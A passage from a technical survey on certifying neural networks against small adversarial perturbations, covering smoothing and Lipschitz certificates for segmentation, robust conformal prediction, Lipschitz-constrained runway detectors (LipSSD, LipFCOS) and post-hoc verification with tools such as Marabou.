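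SegCertify solves the first problem by abstaining on uncertain pixels. It assigns a class to a pixel only if the votes show that the class would win more than a fraction τ of all possible noisy copies. All pixels that pass have the same radius, σ·Φ⁻¹(τ), where σ is the strength of the noise and Φ⁻¹ is the inverse normal distribution function. With σ = 0.25 and τ = 0.75, the radius is 0.17.

For the second problem, Fischer and colleagues use the Holm correction, a standard method for handling many statistical tests. It limits the chance of any false certificate in the map to a chosen α. With α = 0.001 and a million pixels, the method can certify pixels only if at least one has a p-value below about one in a billion. If τ is 0.75 and all n copies agree on a pixel, its p-value is 0.75ⁿ, which is small enough only when n is at least 73. With fewer copies, SegCertify would abstain on the entire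 image.

Massena and colleagues ran SegCertify on an unconstrained DeepLabV3 trained with noise and counted abstentions as errors. They chose the best σ for each row of this table.

| ε | Method | Certified pixel accuracy | Network runs per image | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | Lipschitz bound | 81.80% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 53.48% | 60 | 59.8 s |
| 0.1 | SegCertify | 83.13% | 80 | 62.1 s |
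| 0.17 | Lipschitz bound | 77.34% | 1 | 0.1 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 38.91% | 60 | 60.3 s |
| 0.17 | SegCertify | 84.84% | 120 | 63.3 s |

With enough copies, SegCertify is slightly better than the Lipschitz network at ε = 0.1 and clearly better at ε = 0.17, but it takes over 600 times as long. Its accuracy is higher at ε = 0.17 than at ε = 0.1 only because the test at ε = 0.17 used more copies. The comparison is a little uneven because the SegCertify results come from 100 images and the Lipschitz results from the whole test set.

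The factor of 600 overstates the difference in necessary computation. Doubling the number of network runs from 60 to 120 added only three seconds to a total of about a minute, so most of the time must go on something else. Fischer and colleagues reported that their program, which they had not optimised for speed, spent about 30 seconds per image on the statistical tests alone. Measured more fairly, by the number of network runs, SegCertify needs 80 to 120 times as much computation. It is still too slow for a camera that delivers several images per second.

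SegCertify can also certify larger disturbances. In their own tests on Cityscapes, Fischer and colleagues certified 77% of the pixels at a radius of 0.82, using 500 copies and almost four minutes per image. The Lipschitz-constrained network certified the same share at a radius of 0.17. The images in the SegCertify test were twice as large, which accounts for part of the difference. Massena and colleagues acknowledge that their networks cannot match smoothing when there is plenty of time for computation.

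To find out where SegCertify's advantage comes from, both methods were tested on the same Lipschitz-constrained network with 128 × 128 pixel pet photographs. SegCertify needed more than 1,000 noisy copies of each photograph to beat the Lipschitz bound, which made it about 2,000 times slower. This suggests that SegCertify did well on street scenes mainly because it could use a more accurate, unconstrained network.

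Smoothing also leaves gaps in the map. On full-size Cityscapes images, SegCertify abstained on 11% of the pixels at a radius of 0.17, often where two classes meet. *Adaptive Hierarchical Certification for Segmentation Using Randomized Smoothing* reduces the gaps by falling back on a broader class when the exact one is unstable. For example, it might label a pixel "vehicle" when it cannot certify "car" or "truck". The Lipschitz method always returns a complete map, with a limit on how many of its pixels could change.

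### Why small objects are hard to certify

Pixel accuracy can be high even when a map misses an entire object. If a person covers 1% of an image, a map that misses the person can still be 99% correct. The limit on changed pixels applies to any chosen part of the image, so Massena and colleagues also computed certificates for single classes.

One of these tests used Kvasir-SEG, a set of medical images in which the network has to mark polyps, growths on the bowel wall. The false negative rate is the share of true polyp pixels that the network misses. To bound it, the method sorts only the polyp pixels and assumes that the whole disturbance acts on them. The guaranteed upper limit on this rate, averaged over the test images, was 61.2% at ε = 0.1, 76.8% at ε = 0.2 and 87.1% at ε = 0.3. The images were 256 × 256 pixels, so ε = 0.1 is about 0.06 grey levels per colour value. Limits this high are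 of little use to a surgeon, although they also include pixels that the network misses without any disturbance.

Results vary widely between images, which the average does not show. On one example image from Massena and colleagues, a smaller network missed 1% of the polyp pixels, and the certificate guaranteed that a disturbance of length 0.25 could not raise this above 14%.

Results were even weaker for the "person" class in Cityscapes, which was scored by the intersection over union between the predicted and true areas. A disturbance can lower this score by making the network miss pixels that show people or label other pixels as people, so the program tries every way of dividing the budget between these two errors.

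| ε | Lowest possible score for "person" |
|---|---|
| 0 | 47.37 |
| 0.01 | 31.76 |
| 0.025 | 21.15 |
| 0.05 | 11.43 |
| 0.1 | 3.83 |

At ε = 0.1, the method certified over 80% of all pixels on this dataset but almost none of the pixels showing people. The true values may be lower, because the formula in the paper's appendix omits the division by √2. If the program omits it too, the method overestimates the radii.

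A distant runway also covers only a small part of the image, so a certificate for runway pixels would probably have the same problem.

### Why the bound is pessimistic

These limits are upper bounds, and an actual attack may not be able to erase 61% of the polyp pixels. Step 2 allows for any change in the scores up to a length of L·ε, but disturbing the image cannot produce most of these changes. A Cityscapes image has three colour values per pixel and its score map has 19 scores per pixel, so changing the image can produce only a small part of the conceivable changes in the map. The scores of neighbouring pixels also depend on overlapping parts of the image. An attacker therefore cannot shift the scores of chosen pixels by exactly the amount needed to change their class while leaving the scores of all other pixels unchanged.

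To see how far the bound is from real attacks, Massena and colleagues attacked 500 pet photographs with three methods designed for segmentation and kept the most damaging result for each photograph. The network stayed more accurate than its certificate guaranteed, and the gap widened as ε grew. They give three reasons for this:

- The bound is close to the truth only for small disturbances, and larger ones would call for a more robust and less accurate network.
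- As ε grows, the assumed changes in the scores become harder for a real disturbance to produce.
- The attacks may have missed the worst disturbance.

Massena and colleagues suggest ruling out some of the impossible changes by taking into account which part of the image each pixel's score depends on. It would be difficult to do this without losing the speed of the Lipschitz method, since LocalizedLP, a smoothing method that uses such information, took 1,204 seconds per image on Cityscapes. Traditional probabilistic verification also has trouble with large outputs. According to *Scaling Data-Driven Probabilistic Robustness Analysis for Semantic Segmentation Neural Networks*, it tends to become too conservative as the number of outputs grows.

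### A stability certificate that needs no labels

Certified pixel accuracy, like certified accuracy for single labels, needs labelled images. Massena and colleagues define a stability certificate for use in operation, which compares the disturbed map with the network's own undisturbed map. The calculation is the same, except that misclassified pixels keep their radii instead of getting 0. The certificate gives a limit on how many pixels could change class, whether or not they were originally classified correctly.

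The certificate is useful even if the camera image already contains a disturbance. The certificate for the received image covers every image within ε of it, including the undisturbed one if the disturbance is no larger than ε. In that case, the network's map differs from the one it would have produced without the disturbance by at most the certified number of pixels.

The method also works for a single object. In one example, the program takes a connected group of pixels the network has labelled "polyp" and computes how large a disturbance must be to change the labels of 90% of them. On Cityscapes, the team displayed only the groups where changing the labels of more than a set number of pixels would take a disturbance of length at least 0.1, and left the others white. A runway system could check the group of pixels labelled "runway" in the same way.

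As with single labels, stability does not imply correctness. If the network misses an object completely, there is no group of pixels to check.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction addresses a different problem, which is how often the network is right. It turns the output of any classifier into a set of classes that contains the true one with a probability of at least 1 − α, where the engineer chooses α. The usual version, split conformal prediction, works as follows:

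1. Choose a nonconformity score s(x, y), which is high when class y fits the network's output for image x badly.
2. Compute the score of the true class for each of n labelled calibration images that took no part in training.
3. Sort these scores and take the one at position (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up, as the threshold q.
4. For a new image, return every class whose score is at most q.

With 99 calibration images and α = 0.1, q is the 90th smallest score. If the new image comes from the same source as the calibration images, the score of its true class is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th when added to the other 99, so it is at most q with at least 90% probability.

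The guarantee, called coverage, is an average over all images. A predictor with 90% coverage could be right on every clear image and fail on most hazy ones, if hazy ones are rare. A poor network has to include more classes in its sets than a good one to reach the same coverage.

An attack breaks the assumption that the new image comes from the same source. The attacker removes the true class from the set by raising its score above q. According to *Ensuring Calibration Robustness in Split Conformal Prediction Under Adversarial Attacks* (2025), Gendler and colleagues showed in 2022 that ordinary conformal prediction loses its coverage under disturbances of limited ℓ2 length.

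### Keeping the coverage under attack

A Lipschitz-constrained network makes this easy to correct, because it limits how far an attack can raise the score. The method comes from another DEEL paper, by Massena, Andéol and colleagues (2025), in *Efficient Robust Conformal Prediction via Lipschitz-Bounded Networks*. Their nonconformity score is

s(x, y) = 1 − sigmoid((f_y(x) − b) / T),

where f_y(x) is the network's score for class y, b and T are fixed numbers, and the sigmoid function squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. The steepest slope of the sigmoid is 1/4. If each class score is 1-Lipschitz, a disturbance of length ε can therefore change s by at most ε/(4T). Raising the threshold from q to q + ε/(4T) restores the guarantee. If the true class had a score of at most q before the attack, its score is still below the new threshold afterwards.

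Suppose q is 0.60 and an image has scores of 0.20 for "runway", 0.63 for "taxiway" and 0.90 for "road". The ordinary set contains only "runway". With T = 0.1 and ε = 0.02, the threshold rises by 0.05 to 0.65, so the robust set contains "runway" and "taxiway".

The increase is the same for every image, so the program computes it once and needs almost no extra time in use. Competing methods estimate the effect of an attack separately for each image, by smoothing or with a verification program.

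Massena and colleagues tested the method on ImageNet with α = 0.1 and ε = 0.02 and compared it with CAS, a smoothing method that used 1,024 noisy copies of each image.

| Method | Average set size | Measured coverage | Time per image |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAS | 1,000 classes | 100% | 7.92 s |
| Lipschitz bound | 111 classes | 97.4% | 0.012 s |

The sets from CAS listed every ImageNet class, so they contained no information. The Lipschitz method excluded almost nine tenths of the classes and was 660 times faster. CAS could be tested on only 500 images, but the Lipschitz method's results changed little when it was run on the same number, with 118.5 classes and a coverage of 97.5%.

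A list of 111 classes is still too long for most purposes. The coverage was well above the requested 90%, so the sets were larger than necessary. The disturbance was also tiny. Spread evenly over an ImageNet picture, it changes each colour value by about 0.013 grey levels. On three datasets with smaller images and fewer classes, the method gave smaller sets than its competitors, including one based on formal verification. It works only for the ℓ2 norm, whereas several competitors also handle ℓ1 and ℓ∞.

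Some users may prefer to keep the small ordinary sets and find out how much coverage an attack could remove. For them, Massena and colleagues take a second group of labelled images and add the largest possible change, ε/(4T), to the score of each true class. The share of images whose scores stay below the original threshold, after a correction for chance, is a lower limit on the coverage under attack. They proved that these limits hold for every attack and for all values of ε at once, with a chosen probability such as 99.99%. Using a second group of images avoids a mistake in two earlier proofs, by Gendler and colleagues in 2022 and Zargarbashi and colleagues in 2024, which treated a number calculated from the calibration images as if it were fixed in advance.

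### Conformal prediction on runway images

Neither the segmentation certificate nor the robust prediction sets appear to have been tested on runway images in published work. *Robust Vision-Based Runway Detection through Conformal Prediction and Conformal mAP* (Zouzou, Andéol and colleagues, 2025) comes closest. It applies ordinary conformal prediction to runway bounding boxes, using two YOLO detectors and the first LARD dataset. The team included Airbus researchers.

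The aim was to make the box contain the whole runway. The two detectors had mAP scores of 96.88 and 98.13, but these fell to 0.77 and 1.31 when a box also had to contain the whole runway to count as correct. Almost every box overlapped the runway well but cut off a small part of it.

Zouzou and colleagues corrected this by enlarging the boxes. On calibration images, they measured how far each side of the true box lay outside the predicted one, and chose a margin for each side that would be too small in at most α/4 of cases. At least one of the four margins would then be too small in at most α of cases. With α = 0.3, the enlarged boxes should contain the whole runway at least 70% of the time, and in the tests they did so in 73.9% to 77.1% of cases. The margins averaged about 7 to 12 pixels per side and made the boxes 11% to 16% longer and wider. The stricter score rose to between 52.7 and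 56.9, while the ordinary mAP fell by at most about 4 points.

About a quarter of the enlarged boxes still cut off part of the runway. A smaller α would reduce this share but require larger boxes. When the detector misses the runway completely, there is no box to enlarge.

In the paper's title, "robust" refers to boxes that overlap the runway well and contain all of it. The guarantee does not cover attacks. Zouzou and colleagues note that the guarantee depends on the calibration images matching the operating conditions. They cite the Lipschitz method for robust prediction sets but do not apply it.

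Work on landing systems also deals with statistical uncertainty. *Predictive Uncertainty for Runtime Assurance of a Real-Time Computer Vision-Based Landing System* (2025) describes a network that locates points on the runway and estimates its error for each, so that a monitor can reject faulty outputs. *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026) lists conformal prediction among the methods for discarding uncertain outputs and uses runway detection as its test case.

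Extending the guarantee of Zouzou and colleagues to attacks would require a limit on how far a perturbation of length ε can move each side of the predicted box. The margins could then grow by that amount, as the threshold does for class labels. Box filtering is another obstacle, because a small change in the confidence scores can replace one box with another.

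## Lipschitz-constrained runway detectors

In July 2026, Lébé and colleagues published two object detectors that consist mostly of 1-Lipschitz layers, and tested them on runway images. LipSSD is a constrained version of SSD, the Single Shot MultiBox Detector, and LipFCOS is a constrained version of FCOS, a newer detector. Both still found many runways under attacks that ruined the original detectors' performance. These results are empirical, and neither detector has a robustness certificate.

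The only earlier work they cite comes from shipping. In *Lipschitz Constrained Neural Networks for Robust Object Detection at Sea*, Becktor, Schöller and colleagues (2020) added spectral normalisation and GroupSort to RetinaNet, a common detector, to help autonomous ships recognise objects. The modified network outperformed the standard one at moderate noise levels. The task had only two object classes, and the tests covered noise and blur but not adversarial attacks.

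### Why the team chose SSD

SSD passes an image through a backbone, a stack of convolutions that turns it into feature maps. A feature map is a grid in which each position holds a list of numbers about one part of the image. Further convolutions shrink the grid, and the detector reads six maps of different sizes, using the finest for small objects and the coarsest for large ones. At each position it starts from several default boxes with preset sizes and shapes. A classification head scores each default box for every class and for "background", and a box-regression head computes how to move and stretch the box to fit the object. The detector then discards boxes with low scores and removes duplicates by non-maximum suppression (NMS), which keeps the box with the highest score, deletes any others that overlap it heavily, and repeats this with the remaining boxes.

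To constrain a detector, engineers need a known Lipschitz constant for each operation. Lébé and colleagues ruled out transformer detectors because standard attention has no finite constant. Two-stage detectors such as Faster R-CNN propose regions and then cut out each region's features, which is harder to control. The branching blocks in recent YOLO versions are also harder to control. SSD is mostly a plain chain of convolutions, and researchers often use it to test defences against attacks.

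SSD dates from 2016, but on undisturbed runway images from LARD 2.0, its unconstrained version came within two points of the YOLO detector that Bougacha and colleagues trained.

### Which layers are 1-Lipschitz

Lébé and colleagues rebuilt the backbone, the later convolutions and the classification head. Most convolutions use reshaped-kernel orthogonalisation (RKO). For the one layer with a dilated kernel, which their RKO code does not support, they used DEEL's adaptive orthogonal convolution. GroupSort replaces ReLU, and ℓ2-norm pooling replaces max pooling, which keeps only the largest value in each patch.

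The team left one max-pooling layer unchanged. It takes the maximum over 3 × 3 patches and moves one position at a time, so each value belongs to nine patches. If a disturbance raises one value in an all-zero map to 1, nine outputs change from 0 to 1, and the length of the change grows from 1 to √9 = 3. The layer's Lipschitz constant is therefore 3. The team kept the layer because ℓ2-norm pooling would not have helped with overlapping patches and they wanted to stay close to the original SSD.

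The bound still holds with a known constant of 3, but any radius calculated from it is smaller. The finest of the six feature maps branches off before this layer, and the other five after it. If all the other layers are 1-Lipschitz, class scores have a constant of 1 on the finest map and 3 on the other five, where the same margin therefore gives a third of the radius. SSD should find distant runways mainly on the finest map because they are small.

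Lébé and colleagues leave the box-regression head unconstrained because they consider it an open question how well Lipschitz networks can handle regression. The approximation theorems that Brau and colleagues review do not answer this question, since they apply only to networks with one output and a box needs four.

In a small experiment for the student project *1-Lipschitz Layers Beyond Classification*, Tran (2024) trained a reduced SSD to find house numbers in street photographs. A fully 1-Lipschitz version scored 0. A version with looser limits on its first and last layers scored 61.75 on undisturbed pictures and 52.63 under attack, while an ordinary network fell from 78.79 to 42.07. Tran concluded that full constraints are impractical for detection. However, a score of exactly 0 could also mean that training failed, and LipFCOS later worked with constraints on all but its last box layers.

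Even with an unconstrained head, changes in the box coordinates can be bounded. In SSD the head is a single convolution for each feature map, so one could calculate its largest singular value after training and multiply it by the Lipschitz constant of the layers before it. The product would limit how far a disturbance can move the head's outputs. Lébé and colleagues do not report this number, and it may be large because nothing in the training keeps it small.

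### SLipSSD and LipFCOS

SLipSSD, a variant of LipSSD, relaxes the constraint to gain accuracy. It multiplies the output of each convolution by √(fan-out/fan-in), where fan-out and fan-in are the numbers of outputs and inputs of the layer. A convolution that turns 64 channels into 128 can therefore have a Lipschitz constant of up to 1.41. In a chain of such layers, the intermediate channel counts cancel, so the combined factor depends only on the first and last counts. A standard SSD goes from 3 colour channels to 512 channels at its finest feature map, which gives a factor of √(512/3), or about 13. The resulting bound is looser than LipSSD's but still known.

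At each position of its feature maps, FCOS predicts class scores, the distances to the four sides of a box, and a "centerness" score that is high near the middle of an object. It uses no default boxes, and it combines coarse and fine maps in a feature pyramid. In LipFCOS, Lébé and colleagues constrained the backbone, the pyramid and the convolutions that lead to the outputs, leaving only the final convolutions for the box and the centerness score unconstrained. For runways, they also removed the two coarsest maps because the dataset contains only small objects and training was more stable without these maps.

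### Results on runway images

Lébé and colleagues trained the detectors on about 57,000 LARD images of 1024 × 1024 pixels, then tested them without attacks on about 52,000 others. Attacks on images of this size take a lot of computation, so they attacked only a random sample of 1,000 test images.

They used four attacks on the runway detectors, all with a budget of ε = 1. Two follow the gradient for 40 steps to increase the error in either the class scores or the box positions. The other two take 50 steps and try to create false detections (fabrication) or erase real ones (vanishing). On other datasets, they also used two attacks that make the detector confuse one class with another, but these don't apply to LARD because "runway" is its only class.

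All figures are mAP@50:

| Detector | Undisturbed | Class-score attack | Box-position attack | Fabrication | Vanishing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| SSD | 95.1 | 2.6 | 1.6 | 4.3 | 16.0 |
| SLipSSD | 95.4 | 17.2 | 15.4 | 34.8 | 24.4 |
| LipSSD | 94.8 | 22.4 | 20.3 | 45.8 | 47.7 |
| FCOS | 96.5 | 16.0 | 2.2 | 7.5 | 5.2 |
| LipFCOS | 88.8 | 67.1 | 37.4 | 87.7 | 82.4 |

LipSSD scored only 0.3 points below SSD on undisturbed images and far above it under every attack. It was still fragile, losing half its score under the mildest attack and almost four fifths under the harshest. LipFCOS lost 7.7 points on undisturbed images, but fabrication and vanishing attacks barely lowered its score. The box-position attack harmed it most, reducing its score to 37.4. The unconstrained box layers may be responsible, although on street scenes this attack harmed LipFCOS no more than the class-score attack did.

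Distant runways are probably easier to attack because they appear small. In LARD 2.0 images, which have a 60° field of view, a runway 45 m wide and 3 km long covers a box of only about 7 × 16 pixels when seen from 6,000 m before its threshold. That box holds 336 colour values. An attacker who used the whole budget of 1 on them could change each by about 14 grey levels, whereas spreading it over the full image would change each value by only 0.14. A box this small also fails the overlap test after an error of one or two pixels. On street scenes, which contain larger objects, an ordinary SSD kept a score of 21 to 35 at the same image size and budget.

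A sample of 1,000 images is large enough to compare LipSSD with SSD, the main comparison. If mAP behaved like a simple percentage, the sampling error would be about three points in either direction, far less than the gap between the two detectors. But Lébé and colleagues give one result per detector, with no spread over repeated training runs, so differences of a few points are weak evidence that one detector is better.

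### Why the loss of accuracy varies

The team also tested the SSD variants on KITTI, a set of street scenes with cars, cyclists and pedestrians, and on Pascal VOC, a general benchmark with 20 classes that range from aeroplanes to sofas. These are the scores on undisturbed images:

| Dataset | Classes | Training images | SSD | SLipSSD | LipSSD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LARD | 1 | 57,000 | 95.1 | 95.4 | 94.8 |
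| KITTI | 3 | 5,000 | 79.8 | 80.0 | 76.8 |
| Pascal VOC | 20 | 16,000 | 78.7 | 65.1 | 56.6 |

LipSSD lost 0.3 points on runways, 3.0 on KITTI street scenes and 22.1 on Pascal VOC. The loss grows with the number of classes, which makes sense because a network whose scores can change only slowly has to separate every class from every other. Lébé and colleagues suggest that robustness is harder to achieve on datasets like Pascal VOC. Training set size does not explain the pattern, since KITTI has the fewest images but a small loss.

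The number of classes cannot fully explain the drop in performance either. The constraint lowered FCOS's score by 7.7 points on runways, with one class, but by only 4.0 on KITTI (from 78.7 to 74.7), with three. LipFCOS also lost much more than LipSSD on the same runway images, possibly because the team trained it with the original FCOS losses, while LipSSD's loss has a temperature that can be set to favour accuracy.

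On Pascal VOC, SLipSSD recovered 8.5 of the 22.1 points lost, so the strictness of the bound accounts for part of that loss. On KITTI, it scored slightly higher than the unconstrained SSD.

The constraint still improved scores under attack on both datasets. On KITTI at ε = 1, LipSSD scored between 65.3 and 76.4 under the six attacks, while SSD scored between 20.9 and 34.8. At ε = 3, SSD scored 1.6 under the vanishing attack, SLipSSD 43.2 and LipSSD 64.9. On Pascal VOC at ε = 3, LipSSD scored between 16.6 and 52.0, while SSD scored at most 2.6.

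Scores under attack cannot be compared directly across datasets. The Pascal VOC images measured 300 × 300 pixels, so a perturbation of ε = 3, spread evenly, changes each colour value by about 1.5 grey levels, ten times the change in the runway tests.

### No pretrained backbones

Developers usually build a detector on a backbone pretrained to classify ImageNet photographs. Its early layers already recognise edges, textures and shapes, so the detector has less to learn from its own training images. Lébé and colleagues had to train LipSSD's backbones from scratch, because forcing every singular value of a pretrained layer towards 1 would change what the layer computes.

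The lack of pretraining probably hurts performance most on Pascal VOC, where the network must learn 20 kinds of object from 16,000 images. LARD has 57,000 images of runways, which all look much alike. The published results do not separate the effect of the Lipschitz constraint from that of missing pretraining. Separating them would require training an SSD on the same images with and without pretrained weights.

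Lébé and colleagues expect complex datasets to require larger models or 1-Lipschitz backbones pretrained on ImageNet. Hu and colleagues have built 1-Lipschitz classifiers with a billion weights, but these contain no convolutions and could not be used in SSD without a redesign.

ANITI plans to fill the gap through its chair on 1-Lipschitz networks. The chair intends to release pretrained networks for satellite images, time series, language and medical images, and to train them by self-supervised learning, which needs no labels. At the time of the plan, ANITI knew of no published work on self-supervised 1-Lipschitz networks. The chair also wants to try transformers and to find ways to adapt a pretrained network to a new task without losing its guarantees.

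The Lipschitz bound would still hold after such an adaptation, because the layers enforce it for any weights, but the network would have to learn new margins. ANITI's list does not include images from a landing camera. Satellite images show runways, but from above rather than along the approach path.

### Trading accuracy for robustness

LipSSD uses the temperature from DEEL's work on classifiers. The classification part of its loss is

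(1/τ) · CE(τ · f(x), y),

where CE is cross-entropy and f(x) are the class scores. As in the classifiers, a high τ favours accuracy and a low τ favours large margins. The division by τ keeps the gradient from growing with it, which would otherwise shift the balance between the classification and box parts of the loss. The box part has no temperature.

Lébé and colleagues trained several SLipSSD networks on Pascal VOC with different values of the temperature τ. Lowering τ reduced the score on undisturbed images but raised it under the vanishing attack. The same trade-off appeared under the box-position attack, even though τ acts only on the classification loss. They suggest that the temperature changes which features the backbone learns, which then benefits both heads. This is plausible because the heads share the same feature maps.

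### Combining the constraint with adversarial training

The usual defence for detectors is adversarial training. Each training step alters images to try to fool the current network, then trains the network on them. This can make the network resistant to the attacks used in training without protecting it from others.

To see whether the two defences work together, Lébé and colleagues applied Haichao Zhang and Jianyu Wang's 2019 method. They trained SSD and SLipSSD on class-score and box-position attacks with ε = 1, then tested them on Pascal VOC with ε = 5. They did not use the last four attacks in this table for training.

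| Attack | SSD | SLipSSD | SSD, adversarially trained | SLipSSD, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 78.7 | 65.1 | 64.1 | 61.2 |
| Class score | 0.8 | 2.7 | 16.8 | 13.2 |
| Box position | 1.7 | 7.2 | 33.3 | 31.9 |
| DAG (wrong classes) | 0.0 | 0.7 | 15.1 | 20.3 |
| Fabrication | 0.7 | 8.3 | 32.6 | 36.2 |
| Vanishing | 0.9 | 7.3 | 33.1 | 34.7 |
| Mislabelling | 0.5 | 13.6 | 38.4 | 53.7 |

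With both defences, the detector did better on all four unfamiliar attacks and slightly worse on the two it had trained on. The paper's summary reports gains of up to 15 points, but only the gain against mislabelling was that large. The other three gains were 5.2, 3.6 and 1.6 points, and the detector scored 2.9 points lower on undisturbed images. The defences complement each other, but most of the benefit is against mislabelling, which cannot happen in a runway detector with a single class.

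The table also shows that, on this dataset, an ordinary SSD with adversarial training withstood attacks better than a SLipSSD without it. The two scored almost the same on undisturbed images, 64.1 and 65.1, but the SSD scored much higher under every attack, for example 33.1 against 7.3 when the attack tried to erase objects. The comparison does not include LipSSD, the stricter version.

Lébé and colleagues report no results for an adversarially trained detector on LARD or KITTI. Their runway results therefore show that a constrained detector is more robust than an undefended one, but not whether it is more robust than one protected by adversarial training, the usual defence.

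Training a LipSSD takes about twice as long as training an ordinary SSD, but the constraint adds no cost in use.

### What the attacks leave untested

All of the attacks are white-box, meaning that the attacker knows the network's weights, which makes the test demanding. The team also chose the number of steps so that each attack used its full budget against every detector. But these are standard attacks designed for ordinary detectors, and one that exploits the structure of LipSSD could do more damage. An attacker could also try all four runway attacks on each image and keep the most damaging result, which could push the score below the lowest figure in the table.

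In the runway tests, Lébé and colleagues considered only disturbances with an ℓ2 norm of up to ε = 1. They did not test noise, blur, haze, glare or printed patches.

Another limitation is that LARD 2.0 is entirely synthetic, and its training and test images come from the same five sources. The comparison on undisturbed images also uses the lenient mAP@50, so a constrained backbone could in principle produce less precise boxes without lowering the score.

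When attacks made SSD detect false runways, the changes to the image looked mostly like unstructured noise, while successful attacks on LipSSD more often followed runway-like shapes in the image. This suggests that LipSSD relies more on features a person would also associate with a runway, but the evidence consists of a few selected examples.

These results come from one paper. They would be much stronger if another group confirmed them using real landing footage and an adversarially trained detector for comparison.

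### What a certificate would have to cover

LipSSD's class scores have a known Lipschitz bound, but a bound on the scores does not amount to a certificate for the detector. A full certificate would have to prove that no disturbance of length ε can remove a runway from the final list of boxes, move its box too far or add a false one. This requires guarantees for five parts of the process:

1. The class scores have to stay on the right side. For a single default box, the margin between "runway" and "background" gives a certified radius in the same way as for an image label.
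2. The right box has to stay above the confidence threshold. To exclude false runways, every wrong box also has to stay below it. SSD starts from 8,732 default boxes in a 300 × 300 image and from many more in a larger one.
3. The box has to stay close enough to the runway. For the distant runway of 7 × 16 pixels, even a perfect box drops below an overlap of one half if all four sides move inwards by about 1.4 pixels. SSD also computes a box's width and height with an exponential function, which has no finite Lipschitz constant unless its input stays within a known range.
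4. Duplicate removal must not replace a good box with a bad one. Suppose two overlapping boxes have confidence scores of 0.90 and 0.89, and only the first fits the runway well. A disturbance that changes each score by 0.01 can reverse their order, and NMS then deletes the good box.
5. The remaining boxes have to match the right runways. When several runways are in view, a small movement can change which true box a prediction overlaps most. To certify a score such as mAP, the proof also needs an upper limit on the number of false boxes, because these reduce precision.

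The closest Lipschitz certificate so far is Massena and colleagues' certificate for pixel maps, which bounds the share of an object's pixels that a disturbance can make the network miss. Their sum of squared radii might also bound how many default boxes can change class, but it would not cover box positions or NMS.

Ordinary detectors can be certified end to end, but this takes a lot of computation. Chiang, Kumar and colleagues (2020), in *Detection as Regression*, run the complete detector, including NMS, on 2,000 noisy copies of an image. They take the median of each box coordinate and treat the class label as a fifth coordinate. With Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, a perturbation of length ε can move the median only as far as the percentiles Φ(−ε/σ) and Φ(ε/σ) of the original results, where Φ is the standard normal distribution function. For σ = 0.25 and ε = 0.36, these are roughly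 the 7th and 93rd percentiles.

This gives a lower and an upper limit for each of the four box coordinates. The program checks all 16 combinations of these limits and uses the one that overlaps least with the true box. The detector can return different numbers of boxes, in different orders, for different noisy copies, so the program first groups the boxes by class and location and sorts them. Otherwise the median might mix coordinates from different objects.

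On COCO, a large benchmark of everyday scenes, this procedure lowered a YOLO detector's average precision from 48.66 to 32.04, with a certified average precision of only 4.18. The true robustness is probably much higher, since an attack on the smoothed detector reduced its recall by just 1.1%. Chiang and colleagues acknowledge that their certified scores are far too low for practical use.

Other groups have tried to verify conventional detectors. *VerifIoU* (Cohen, Ducoffe and colleagues, 2024) bounds the overlap of a single runway box but leaves NMS to future work. According to Lébé and colleagues, Nirala and Sarkar certified a modified YOLO runway detector in 2025 for the ℓ∞ norm, on cropped images of 128 × 128 pixels. *IoUCert* (Brückner, 2026) extends verification to variants of SSD and older YOLO models, and *Certifying the Full YOLO Pipeline* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026) includes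 NMS in a probabilistic check that objects do not disappear.

None of this work supplies a certificate for LipSSD or LipFCOS, and nothing published since July 2026 appears to either. In October, Brau and colleagues listed segmentation and text among the tasks to which researchers had extended Lipschitz certificates, but did not list object detection.

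## Verifying a network after training, and how the approaches compare

Post-hoc verification starts with a trained network, whereas engineers have to choose a Lipschitz-constrained network before training. An engineer gives the network's weights, a set of inputs and a condition on the output to a separate program called a verifier, which tries to prove that the condition holds for every input in the set. The set might contain all images within some distance of a given image, or the same image at slightly different brightness levels. Almost all published proofs about runway networks come from verifiers or from networks trained to be checked by one.

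### Exact search

An exact verifier searches for a counterexample, an input in the set whose output breaks the condition. If the search finishes without finding one, the condition holds for the whole set.

In a network with ReLU activations, the program searches case by case. Each case fixes which units pass their input on and which block it, so the network becomes a linear function and the question is easy to settle. As with the exact Lipschitz constant, the number of cases can double with every unit, and Liu and colleagues note that the problem is NP-complete. Solvers do much better than trying every case, because many units cannot switch between the two within a small set of inputs, and the program can discard whole groups of cases at once.

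Elboher, Elsaleh and colleagues (2024) measured how much computation this takes on an Airbus prototype, in *Robustness Assessment of a Runway Object Classifier for Safe Aircraft Taxiing*. The network labels what is in front of a taxiing aircraft as an aircraft, a vehicle, a person or nothing. The images came from cameras on 400 flights, and the team shrank them to 32 × 32 greyscale pixels. The network has about 8,000 ReLU units and labels 85.3% of test images correctly.

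The team used Marabou, an exact solver that in theory always reaches an answer but in practice may not reach one in time. They first allowed every pixel to change by up to 0.05, or about 13 grey levels. Among 1,097 correctly labelled images, they proved the label stable for 235 and found a counterexample for 325. The solver left the other 537, almost half, undecided, although each query could run for over six hours. The team had already set aside another 48 images because the analysis ran out of time. The completed proofs took 315 seconds on average.

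Changes in brightness were much easier to verify. The team proved that 958 of the 1,097 images keep their label when all pixels become lighter or darker together by up to 0.5, half the full range. A shift of 0.5 has an ℓ2 length of 16 in these images, far larger than any certified radius for a Lipschitz network. But a brightness shift varies only one number, while noise varies 1,024, one per pixel, so the proof for each image covers only a line through the space of images.

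Elboher and colleagues modelled brightness changes by adding an input unit whose value the network adds to every pixel. This let them vary brightness and noise together, which is closer to outdoor conditions. They also avoided 59% of the queries by reusing earlier results, because a network that is stable at one perturbation budget is stable at every smaller one, and a counterexample at one budget is also a counterexample at every larger one.

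### Propagating bounds

A less computationally intensive kind of verifier calculates a range that must contain the output. If every value in the range satisfies the condition, the proof is complete. If not, the network may still be robust, because the range may be wider than necessary.

The simplest version, interval bound propagation, tracks the lowest and highest value of every unit. Take a network with one input x and two hidden units:

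- h₁ = ReLU(2x)
- h₂ = ReLU(x + 0.3)
- output = h₁ − h₂

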